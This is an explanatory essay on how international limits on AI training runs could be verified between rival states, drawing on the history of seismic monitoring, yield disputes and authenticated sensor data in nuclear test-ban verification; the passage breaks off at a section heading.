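# Verifying AI agreements between hostile states

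## What would have to be verified, and what does hostility take away?

Verification is how states judge whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Arms control treaties have long depended on it, and the proposed international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would too, because a state that restrains itself while its rival carries on may fall behind. Most of the methods that researchers have proposed for AI rely on help from the inspected state, which admits inspectors, leaves monitoring equipment connected and hands over records about its data centres. A hostile government can withdraw this help within days, and the methods differ greatly in how much the other side can still find out afterwards.

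Suppose that two rival states agree to declare every training run (the computation that produces an AI model from data) above a set number of arithmetic operations. Each state is then both the verifier of its rival and an inspected state. The agreement bans no technology, which makes it milder than some real proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. Such a cap would need the same checks, because a state can't enforce a limit on runs it doesn't know about.

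Much of the technical groundwork comes from three reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of verification and lists the engineering each still lacks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a University of Oxford report, examines five families of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's 2024 report for MIRI covers tracking chips, ruling out large training runs and certifying tests of finished models, and MIRI's *Summary* describes it in plain language.

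### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No treaty like the example exists. The United States and China have a dialogue, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts among the most important results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese passages, which nearly match except that the White House text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither passage contains a limit or a provision for checking.

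The next talks took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The following day President Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military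 AI*. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Researchers have gone further than the two governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American and Chinese authors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how governance goals can become concrete claims that another state could check. They discuss three complementary approaches, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

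### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts in small steps until the model performs well on its training data. For the largest models, this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers do it on AI chips, which are processors built to do many multiplications and additions at once. They install thousands of these chips in data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast links between the chips.

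The usual unit for the work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations that each can do per second, times the fraction of that speed that the chips really reach, times the length of the run in seconds. With round figures, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform

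10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A quarter as many chips would reach the same total in a year, so a state that wants to avoid detection can use fewer chips and run them for longer.

Compute is attractive to regulate because it is physical. Chips sit in one place and come from a few factories, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to count. But compute is a crude measure of danger, and MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. If algorithms improve, a training run below the threshold may produce a model that once needed a run above it, so the two states would have to revise the threshold from time to time. Most chips used for running finished models can also train new ones, so an inspector who finds a hall full of chips can tell what they could be used for but learns little about their current use.

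### Declared and undeclared runs

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, which closely fit the example agreement. The first is to check declared activity. A state reports that it trained a certain model on certain chips between certain dates, using a certain number of FLOP, and the verifier checks that the report is true. The second is to establish that there is no undeclared activity. For this, the verifier must account for all use of the data centres it knows about and satisfy itself that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

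Checking a declared run is hard, particularly if the inspected state wants to keep its code, data and weights secret from an enemy, but the verifier at least has a definite claim to test. It can compare the declaration with the data centre's logs, or repeat a sample of the computation on hardware that both sides trust and see whether the results match.

The only claim to test about undeclared runs is that there are none. Finding one hidden run disproves it, but no number of clean inspections can prove it, because a run could have taken place somewhere else. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. The search also has to cover the inspected state's whole territory and any computing it controls abroad.

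Even inside a known data centre, the verifier must account for computation very precisely. A data centre with 100,000 of the chips described above can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, so an error of 2.5 per cent in the verifier's accounts would be enough to conceal the entire 90-day run. As the legitimate AI industry grows, a cheat needs to divert a smaller share of its computing power.

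Verification is harder when training is dispersed, and MIRI points out that monitoring large data centres gives a would-be cheat a reason to spread a training run over many smaller ones. The feasibility of an agreement depends partly on a technical question, how well this works at the largest scale. Harack and colleagues assume the worst case, in which developers can train across distant sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification would have to cover small data centres too. MIRI prefers to track the chips themselves, because few suppliers can make them and a hidden data centre is harmless without them. This requires a complete inventory, but chips that left the factory before the inventory began would be missing from it at the start.

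Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based layers and the external monitoring devices until research has advanced substantially. Both forecasts mostly concern verification in which the states cooperate. According to Harack and colleagues, a state working alone can use satellite images or intelligence operations to learn the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power, but these methods are of limited use for establishing what the computers calculate.

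### Signatures and fingerprints

Several proposed methods rest on two cryptographic tools that are in everyday use on the internet.

A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer holds a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, which anyone with the public key can check. A chip that holds its own private key can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about its identity, software or location. The signature is not evidence that the statement is true. The chip will sign a false reading if someone spoofs its sensor, and anyone who extracts the key can sign any statement in the chip's name.

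A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a public procedure computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 bits, which can be written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. A state can therefore publish the fingerprint of its training records today, which is called a commitment, and keep the records secret. If it reveals them in five years, its rival can recompute the fingerprint and check whether they are the same records. In practice the state mixes a random number into the file first, so that the rival cannot guess at the contents and test each guess. A commitment lets the rival detect changes made to the records after publication, but not whether the records were false when the state committed to them.

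Both tools rely on mathematical problems remaining hard to solve. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies have not publicly named the affected systems. Two states that want to check each other's sealed records decades from now would have to plan to replace the algorithms in the meantime.

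### Detecting a violation and reassuring a rival

Under the example agreement, the verifier could detect a violation too late to stop it. Suppose a defector brings proof of an undeclared run six months after it ended. By then the model exists, and because it is a file, the inspected state can copy it anywhere. To respond in time, by protest, sanctions or a programme of its own, the verifier needs the evidence before the run starts or during its 90 days. A method that produces findings once a year can still deter cheating, if exposure would hurt the cheating state, but it cannot interrupt a run.

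Reassurance is a further matter, because it has to come from finding nothing. Let p be the verifier's initial estimate of the probability that its rival is cheating, and d the probability that its methods would catch a cheat. If the methods never raise false alarms, then after a period of silence the estimate should fall to

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

If a verifier initially puts the chance of cheating at 20 per cent, finding nothing with methods that catch 95 per cent of violations lowers that figure to about 1 per cent. With methods that catch half, it falls only to 11 per cent. If a breakdown has reduced the detection rate d to 10 per cent, the figure stays above 18 per cent, so finding nothing is almost no evidence of compliance. The weakened methods might still catch a violation by luck, and a cheat would still have to worry about them. A breakdown can therefore destroy reassurance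 even though some chance of detection remains, and the agreement may depend on that reassurance when two rivals each fear that the other is racing ahead.

### Four stages of breakdown

Relations rarely go from cooperation to war in a single step, and different sources of evidence fail at different points on the way.

| Stage | What happens | What the verifier may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Strain | Officials delay visas, dispute findings and answer late | Every source, with gaps and delays |
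| Suspension | Inspectors leave and data exchanges stop | Installed equipment that goes on running |
| Disconnection | The inspected state cuts the links to the equipment or removes it | Older records, insiders and observation from outside |
| Armed conflict | Either side may attack data centres, satellites or cables | Whatever outside sources survive, under constant deception |

The order is typical but not fixed. A government can expel inspectors and cut the cables on the same day, or disconnect one site and leave others connected.

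Strain roughly describes current US-Chinese relations. Washington tightened its controls on chip technology days before the Shenzhen summit. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the new incident channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Suspension has a recent precedent too. Meetings under a 1998 US-China agreement on the safety of ships and aircraft stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. An AI agreement could also lose its inspectors over an unrelated dispute, while both parties were still complying with it. The interruption lasted about twenty months, long enough for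 six consecutive 90-day training runs.

### What a method may need from the inspected state

Whether a source of evidence outlives one of these stages depends on what it requires from the state that it is meant to check. There are five such requirements:

- Entry for people: inspectors who count chips and examine seals, and technicians who repair the monitoring equipment.
- Power and network links: electricity for the equipment, and a connection that carries its readings out of the country.
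- Honest operators: data-centre staff who log their work truthfully and do not feed false signals to the sensors.
- Intact keys: private keys that the inspected state has not extracted from the devices that sign with them.
- Permission to keep equipment in place: a decision, renewed every day, not to unplug or dismantle it.

Some of these losses are easier to notice than others. The verifier knows at once when a state bars inspectors or cuts a cable, but it gets no such warning when operators are dishonest or keys are stolen. MIRI notes that present chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key and using it to report a false location. The false reports would be correctly signed, so the verifier would go on believing them, which is worse than having no reports. Suspension makes this more likely because it leaves the equipment with a hostile state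 for months, with no inspector to check for tampering.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and list only one, national intelligence, as possibly feasible for a state acting alone. They rate its effectiveness as unclear and its findings as harder for third parties to confirm. Verifiers of nuclear testing had a better starting point, because seismometers outside the testing state could detect an underground explosion without any of the other five layers.

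## Why could nuclear tests be detected without the tester's cooperation?

An underground nuclear explosion crushes the surrounding rock and pushes outward in every direction, sending seismic waves through the Earth. A deep, well-sealed shaft can keep the radioactive debris below the surface, but it can't contain the waves. The fastest are P-waves, which alternately compress and stretch the rock, much as sound waves do to air. They travel at about eight kilometres a second just below the crust and reach instruments on other continents within minutes, and the government testing the weapon can't stop them at its border.

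A seismometer records when the ground starts to move. Seismologists know from many earthquakes how long a P-wave takes to cover a given distance, so they can locate the source from the arrival times at several stations. The calculation has four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time of the explosion), so it needs at least four arrival times. More stations reduce the error. Analysts must first decide which signals at different stations belong to the same event. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early test-ban talks, estimates that about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those of Rainier, an American underground test in 1957. Rainier's yield, or explosive energy, was 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT).

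A layer in the upper mantle spreads out the seismic waves from a test, so they are weak or absent between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from the source and strong again farther away. This helped outside observers monitor a very large country. For decades after 1963, no monitoring took place inside the testing states, and verifiers worked mainly with signals from more than 2,000 kilometres away.

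Estimated locations can be badly wrong where nobody has measured the local wave speeds. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device called Gnome in New Mexico, about 350 metres down. The seismic data put it at a depth of about 130 kilometres, where only an earthquake could have happened. Seismologists can remove such errors by correcting for the local crust, but they can derive the corrections only from events whose true position they know.

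### Telling explosions from earthquakes

The first method used the direction the ground moves when the P-wave arrives. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should move up first at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should move down first at some stations. But the P-wave often emerges gradually from the background noise, so nobody can tell whether the ground moved up or down first. The method was also easy to sabotage, because switching a few wires in the instrument reverses the recorded direction.

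A better method compares two kinds of wave. Besides P-waves, which pass through the body of the Earth, an explosion or earthquake produces slower waves that spread over the surface. Seismologists measure the body waves with one magnitude, mb, and the surface waves with another, Ms. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. For a given mb, explosions have a much smaller Ms than shallow earthquakes. An American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Data from Nevada, compiled in 1971, showed an average gap of 0.8 units, which means that the earthquakes' surface waves were more than six times as large. Explosions and earthquakes remained separate down to an mb below 4.

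Seismologists could identify 90 per cent of events with an mb of at least 4.5 as earthquakes because the events were more than 30 kilometres deep or more than 25 kilometres out to sea. They could classify the other 10 per cent by comparing magnitudes. But the researchers who developed this method published their main results from 1963 onwards, too late for the negotiators who needed it.

### The Geneva numbers

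Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to police a ban on all nuclear tests. They had data from only one underground explosion, Rainier, and first motion was the only criterion they accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced for detecting the sound of explosions in the air, and argued that existing earthquake stations could cover underground tests. The Americans wanted five stations to record a clear first motion from each event, and estimated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more by that rule would take about 650 stations worldwide. Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference that the CIA has since released, gives two reasons why the Western side rejected the smaller Soviet network. A one-kiloton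 explosion would never produce clear first motions at as many as five of its stations, and existing stations could not make up the shortfall because their operators could easily falsify the records.

Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. This network would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The rest would need on-site inspection, and estimates of their number ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American). The conference recommended a system along these lines but did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted one after every unidentified suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with every member holding a veto.

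The agreement on the science did not last. In October 1958 the United States carried out a further series of tests, Hardtack II, and concluded that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. When the two sides discussed the new data in late 1959, they split along national lines, as Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes. The Soviet scientists left out readings from the zone of weak signals and fitted one formula to the remaining data, while the Americans kept all the readings and fitted another:

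American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + 2/3 log Y

Here M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. For a one-kiloton explosion, the formulas differ by about half a unit of magnitude. Because small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones, this difference greatly changed how many earthquakes each side counted above the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. The American scientists counted 25,000 a year, and the Soviet scientists counted 3,000.

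Later evidence supported the optimists about detection. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the true number had turned out to be about zero.

The negotiators had to choose a number of inspections long before anyone knew this. In 1961 the United States asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy came down to between eight and ten, while Khrushchev held to two or three. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union still offered three, according to War on the Rocks, which argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Seismologists could not determine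 the right number, and the inspections that reassured the United States looked to the Soviet Union like opportunities for spying. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It contained no provisions for verification, because the parties assumed that national technical means would be enough for the three environments it covered.

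### Vela, the worldwide network and the arrays

Nobody built the Geneva system, but the United States still wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing. It had already begun a large research programme, Vela Uniform, under the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Before 1960, national funding for pure seismology in the United States had been about $0.7 million a year. By 1970, Vela Uniform had cost about $450 million, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna.

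One product was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which had about 125 stations in more than 60 countries. Earlier stations had used different instruments, so their records were hard to compare, and they seldom shared those records with other institutions. The new stations all recorded continuously in one format. With their data, seismologists could routinely compare body and surface waves worldwide for events down to an mb of 4.5. This was just below the 4.75 threshold that the United States had proposed for a treaty in 1960, although detection in Europe and Asia would have needed some extra stations.

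The programme also financed arrays, which are groups of seismometers whose signals a central computer combines. A P-wave from Kazakhstan reaches each sensor of an array in Norway at a slightly different moment. The computer shifts the recordings to compensate for these delays and adds them together, which strengthens the signal, while the random noise at the different sensors partly cancels out. In the ideal case, n sensors improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n. Using different delays makes the array sensitive to waves from another direction, so the delays that give the strongest signal indicate where the wave came from.

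ARPA built an array of 525 sensors in Montana and then looked for a site closer to the Soviet Union. The geology of south-eastern Norway was good for recording Soviet tests, and in June 1968 the American and Norwegian governments signed an agreement to build an array there. The Norwegian array had 22 groups of instruments spread over 110 kilometres, each with six seismometers for P-waves and another for slower waves. The 132 P-wave sensors would ideally improve the signal about elevenfold. A new Norwegian institution, NORSAR, ran the array, and the agreement allowed its data to be shared openly.

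Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the capability that the United States had wanted in 1963. They add that the abandoned Geneva network would have done about ten times better. They made this assessment in hindsight, using explosions that nobody was trying to hide, since underground tests were legal. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of these tests in three decades, which gave seismologists plenty of data on open testing but very little on evasion.

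### Recording through the crises

The first real trial came before most of the new stations existed. The Soviet Union ended a moratorium on testing on 1 September 1961, and on 11 October it carried out its first underground nuclear test, at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. Six stations of the new American network and one in Sweden detected it, at a magnitude of about 4.8. Seismologists apparently recognised it as nuclear at the time, but most lists did not include it as the first Soviet underground test until the 1980s. For two decades, most supporters and opponents of a test ban did not know about one of the best pieces of evidence that underground tests could be detected from abroad.

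The next Soviet underground test received more attention. The Geneva negotiations had collapsed on 29 January 1962 without a joint communiqué. Four days later the Soviet Union exploded a device of an estimated 40 to 50 kilotons in Kazakhstan, and the US Atomic Energy Commission announced the test the same day.

There is only indirect evidence that seismic stations would have detected a Soviet test during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Richards and Zavales describe how the crisis affected the test-ban negotiations but mention no seismic detection from that month. The talks were in recess from 7 September until November, but the stations recorded continuously and without Soviet cooperation. Several had recorded a French test in Algeria that May, so it is reasonable to infer that they would have detected a sizeable Soviet underground test during the crisis.

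The record for the early 1980s is much fuller. Talks on a complete ban began in 1977 and stopped in 1980, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) still plots the magnitudes of Soviet tests from 1964 through 1985. A plan for an American station inside Russia fell through after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, but the stations outside kept operating.

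The Soviet Union could not shut these stations down through diplomacy because it controlled none of the things they depended on. The explosion produced the signal, Norway and other host countries provided the land, and the United States paid. The land and funding could still have been withdrawn. From mid-1971, either Norway or the United States could end their agreement with a year's notice, and in 1976 ARPA announced that it would reduce the Norwegian array because it had decided to spend its money on single stations elsewhere.

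The Soviet Union did have ways to weaken the signal. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that an explosion in a large enough cavity would produce seismic waves up to 300 times smaller, because the rock around it would spring back instead of being crushed. An official American panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield more likely. Such cavities were also hard to make. In 1962 the United States planned one for an explosion of only 100 tons and estimated that it would cost $3.2 million and take a year. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to dig the cavity, though it was not trying to keep the work secret. Loose, dry soil also muffles an explosion, but the ground above is likely to collapse and leave a visible hole.

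Seismology also could not detect preparations for an explosion, however many stations there were. The Soviet Union had clearly been preparing its autumn 1961 test series for some time before the moratorium ended, but the first seismic evidence came when the weapons went off.

### The 150-kiloton dispute

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both said that they observed the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. Stations all over the world could detect explosions of this size and identify them as nuclear. The new difficulty was to measure them, which meant converting a magnitude into a yield. (A limit on AI training would need a similar conversion, from what a rival can observe to the number of operations.)

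The American formula came largely from tests in Nevada, where the upper mantle is hot and absorbs much of a P-wave's energy. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is older and cooler, and absorbs far less. An explosion there produces larger P-waves at a distance than an equal explosion in Nevada, so it is easier to detect, but the formula overestimates its yield. American officials had reason to know this because the formula gave 300 kilotons for the 1965 Longshot test in Alaska, which had a yield of 80.

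Analysts correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount, the bias, from the magnitude before they calculate the yield. For large explosions, Evernden and Marsh give the formula

log Y = 1.25(mb − bias) − 4.95.

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached an mb of about 6.2. Everything then depended on the bias:

| Bias subtracted | Basis for the figure | Yield for mb 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
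| 0 | Nevada formula, uncorrected | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | US government's choice in 1977 | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Analysis of the P-wave's frequencies | about 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Surface waves and P-wave travel times | about 175 kilotons |

The 0.2 correction was deliberately small. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted in 1977 that a correction was necessary but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, because they wanted to be sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. As a result, legal tests near the limit would look like violations, and from 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

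The accusers objected to the correction itself. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complains that the Carter administration made the 1977 change to avoid challenging Moscow, and that tests which had looked like 300 kilotons became legal on paper. It is fair to be suspicious when a government revises its measurements and a diplomatic problem disappears, but an independent check supported this revision. The hot rock under Nevada has little effect on the slow surface waves, so they give a yield without any correction for bias. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected P-wave yields were three to four times larger than the surface-wave yields. The travel times of P-waves, which depend on the same properties of the rock, separately gave a bias of 0.45.

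Even with this correction, five Soviet tests had calculated yields above the limit, averaging about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought small errors in the formula probably explained this, since testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150 would have brought no technical advantage. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, argued that all the Soviet results were within the scatter expected from tests at or below the limit. The seismic evidence therefore could not support the charge, though neither argument proves that every test was legal.

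Officials also misused the margin of error. American estimates were supposed to be accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really have been 300. They did not mention that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less. A cheat could not control the direction of the error, and the test had the same chance of measuring 600 or more. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the same uncertainty because they expected to detect repeated large tests and thought a single one would bring little military benefit.

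Combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the uncertainty. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor of K, and their errors are independent, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). Two methods with a factor of two give 1.6, and three give 1.5. This reduces random error but not systematic error. To correct systematic error directly, the verifier had to calibrate its estimates against the true yields of some explosions at the Soviet site. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data after ratification. The United States delayed ratification, partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet tests, so the data did not arrive until June 1988.

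That year each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. In Nevada the Americans measured their own test with their preferred method, a cable beside the bomb that the shock wave crushes, and got about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had put the same test at 140 kilotons, which was under it. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For four of them, NORSAR's array had recorded a wave that travels through the crust, and the magnitudes matched the published yields to within 30 per cent. The treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits to the success of the joint experiments.

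## How did seismic stations inside rival states stay trusted and running?

A seismic station close to a test site can detect explosions too weak for distant stations to pick up, so Western governments kept asking for stations on Soviet soil, but they did not trust the Soviet Union to run them. Richards and Zavales recount that the Western experts at Geneva in 1958 refused to rely on many stations run by the potential violator, because an operator could falsify the readings by switching a few wires. But foreign operators would have raised Soviet fears of spying.

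Sealed stations that ran without staff were a possible solution. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered to host three automatic stations, but the United States wanted more. In the test-ban talks of 1977 to 1980, the Soviet Union accepted in principle ten sealed stations on its territory, but it wanted Britain to host ten as well. Britain objected, and the talks ended before anyone installed the stations.

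Adleman and Rivest wrote in *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (1978) that the technology to bury seismometers and make them tamperproof apparently existed. The weak point was the link out of the country, because someone could tap the line and replace the recording of a nuclear test with one of quiet ground.

### A message the host can read but not write

The United States could have encrypted the readings, but then the host state could not have checked whether the station was also sending intelligence. Under one early proposal, the Soviet Union would record the encrypted transmissions and receive the key at the end of each month. Adleman and Rivest report that a month's delay was apparently too long, and that handing over keys more often created unacceptable risks. The United States could not hand over the key in advance either. A traditional cipher uses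 the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host that could read the messages could also forge them.

The solution, which Adleman and Rivest tentatively credit to Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt. It works as follows:

1. The United States generates a matched pair of keys. It seals the encrypting key inside the instrument and gives the decrypting key to the Soviet Union.
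2. The instrument adds an agreed pattern to each reading. In an example from Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a message of 48 binary digits is followed by 16 zeros.
3. The instrument encrypts all 64 digits together. This mixes them so thoroughly that nobody can cut off the zeros and attach them to a different reading.
4. The host decrypts the message, checks that it contains only seismic data and passes it on.
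5. The United States decrypts the same message and looks for the zeros. If they are missing, it rejects the message.

A host that wanted to insert a false reading would have to find a 64-digit cipher that decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros. Of the 2^64 possible ciphers, 2^48 do so, and a random guess therefore succeeds with probability

2^48 / 2^64 = 2^−16, or about 1 in 65,000.

Even a lucky guess would produce a random reading, not the one the host wanted. But an old message would still pass the test, so the host could hide an explosion by resending readings from a quiet day. To prevent this, each reading also needs a date or serial number.

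The cipher that Adleman and Rivest describe is now called RSA. In an example with small numbers, the two primes are 3 and 11, their product is 33, and the secret encrypting key is 7. The decrypting key times 7 must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so 3 works. To encrypt the reading 4, the instrument calculates 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. The host receives 16, calculates 16^3 = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets back the remainder 4. To work out the secret key, the host would have to split 33 into its two primes. That is easy here, but nobody knows a practical way to do it for a well-chosen product hundreds of digits long.

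When the signing equipment is inside the seal, the host can no longer tamper with the data by switching wires outside it, but can still cut the cable or try to disturb the ground around the sensor. Attestation by AI chips relies on the same arrangement.

The scheme also left the host vulnerable to forgery, because the United States had generated both keys and could fabricate a record of a Soviet test and publish it. Simmons's 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* solves this by chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. A forger would need the help of every party, and an outside arbiter could confirm that the data were genuine. The paper calls this a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work. However, it assumes that a suitable data-gathering system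 exists and that cheats can only manipulate its data, so it does not address deception of the sensor itself.

### Messages hidden in the signature

The host's check in step 4 has a gap, which Simmons discovered while studying a different treaty problem. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a system in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages would have carried digital signatures that the United States could not forge, but Simmons found that such signatures could also carry secret messages. Ten binary digits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so even a very small leak could have revealed a missile's position.

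Simmons's simplest example hides one binary digit. Suppose the instrument secretly holds two encrypting keys, and the host's decrypting key works equally well with both. The instrument uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. Either way, the host decrypts the message, finds the reading it expected and passes the message on. The receiver, who has both secret keys, encrypts the reading with each and sees which result matches the message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because the host cannot detect the hidden digit, even though it can watch every transmission.

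Some signature schemes have room for much more. In one by Taher ElGamal, a prime p and a number w are public. The signer keeps a number u secret and publishes k = w^u (mod p), where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, calculates x = w^r (mod p), and finds the y that satisfies

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair x and y. Anyone can check it by confirming that k^x · x^y equals w^m (mod p), which works because the left side is w raised to the power ux + ry. Since r can take a vast number of values, every message has a vast number of valid signatures. A dishonest signer can use a secret message as r. The signature still passes the check, and a receiver who knows u can recover the secret:

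r = (m − ux) / y (mod p − 1).

The hidden message can be as long as the open one. Anyone who can read it this way must know u, and could therefore forge the signer's signature. Simmons set out to remove this weakness in *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)*. The weakness would hardly matter to a government that had built the monitoring station and was also receiving the hidden messages.

To guard against hidden messages, a host can insist on a scheme with only one valid signature for each message, and cryptographers later devised systems that provably rule them out. A host would also want its own seismometer beside the foreign one. Without it, the foreign state could hide information in the last few digits of its instrument's readings, which look like noise.

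### American instruments near Semipalatinsk

Governments exchanged seismic data before either bloc had permanent stations on the other's territory. From 1976 a group of experts from both blocs met under the disarmament conference in Geneva and designed a worldwide network. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how the group kept working after the test-ban talks collapsed. In 1984 it ran its first global trial, in which countries mainly exchanged short lists of arrival times and wave sizes. A second trial in 1991 added the recordings themselves. Up to four centres analysed the same data, in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, so no government had to accept its rival's analysis.

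In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. That summer, seismologists from the University of California, San Diego began installing American instruments in Kazakhstan, first at Karkaralinsk and later at Bayanaul and Karasu. The stations were about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk.

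The stations had no Soviet tests to record at first, because the Soviet Union had suspended testing in August 1985. The seismologists recorded earthquakes and background noise, and learned how well the local rock carried weak signals. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet authorities required the seismologists to switch off the instruments during each nuclear test. That September, the stations did record chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons, set off to calibrate the instruments.

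The Americans therefore lost their close-up recordings when they mattered most for verification. Stations abroad still recorded the large tests, and the calibration work in Kazakhstan made their data more useful. An order to switch off the close-up stations could also warn the Americans that a test was coming. But the arrangement would have given little protection against small secret tests, which distant stations might miss.

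### A network with 337 facilities

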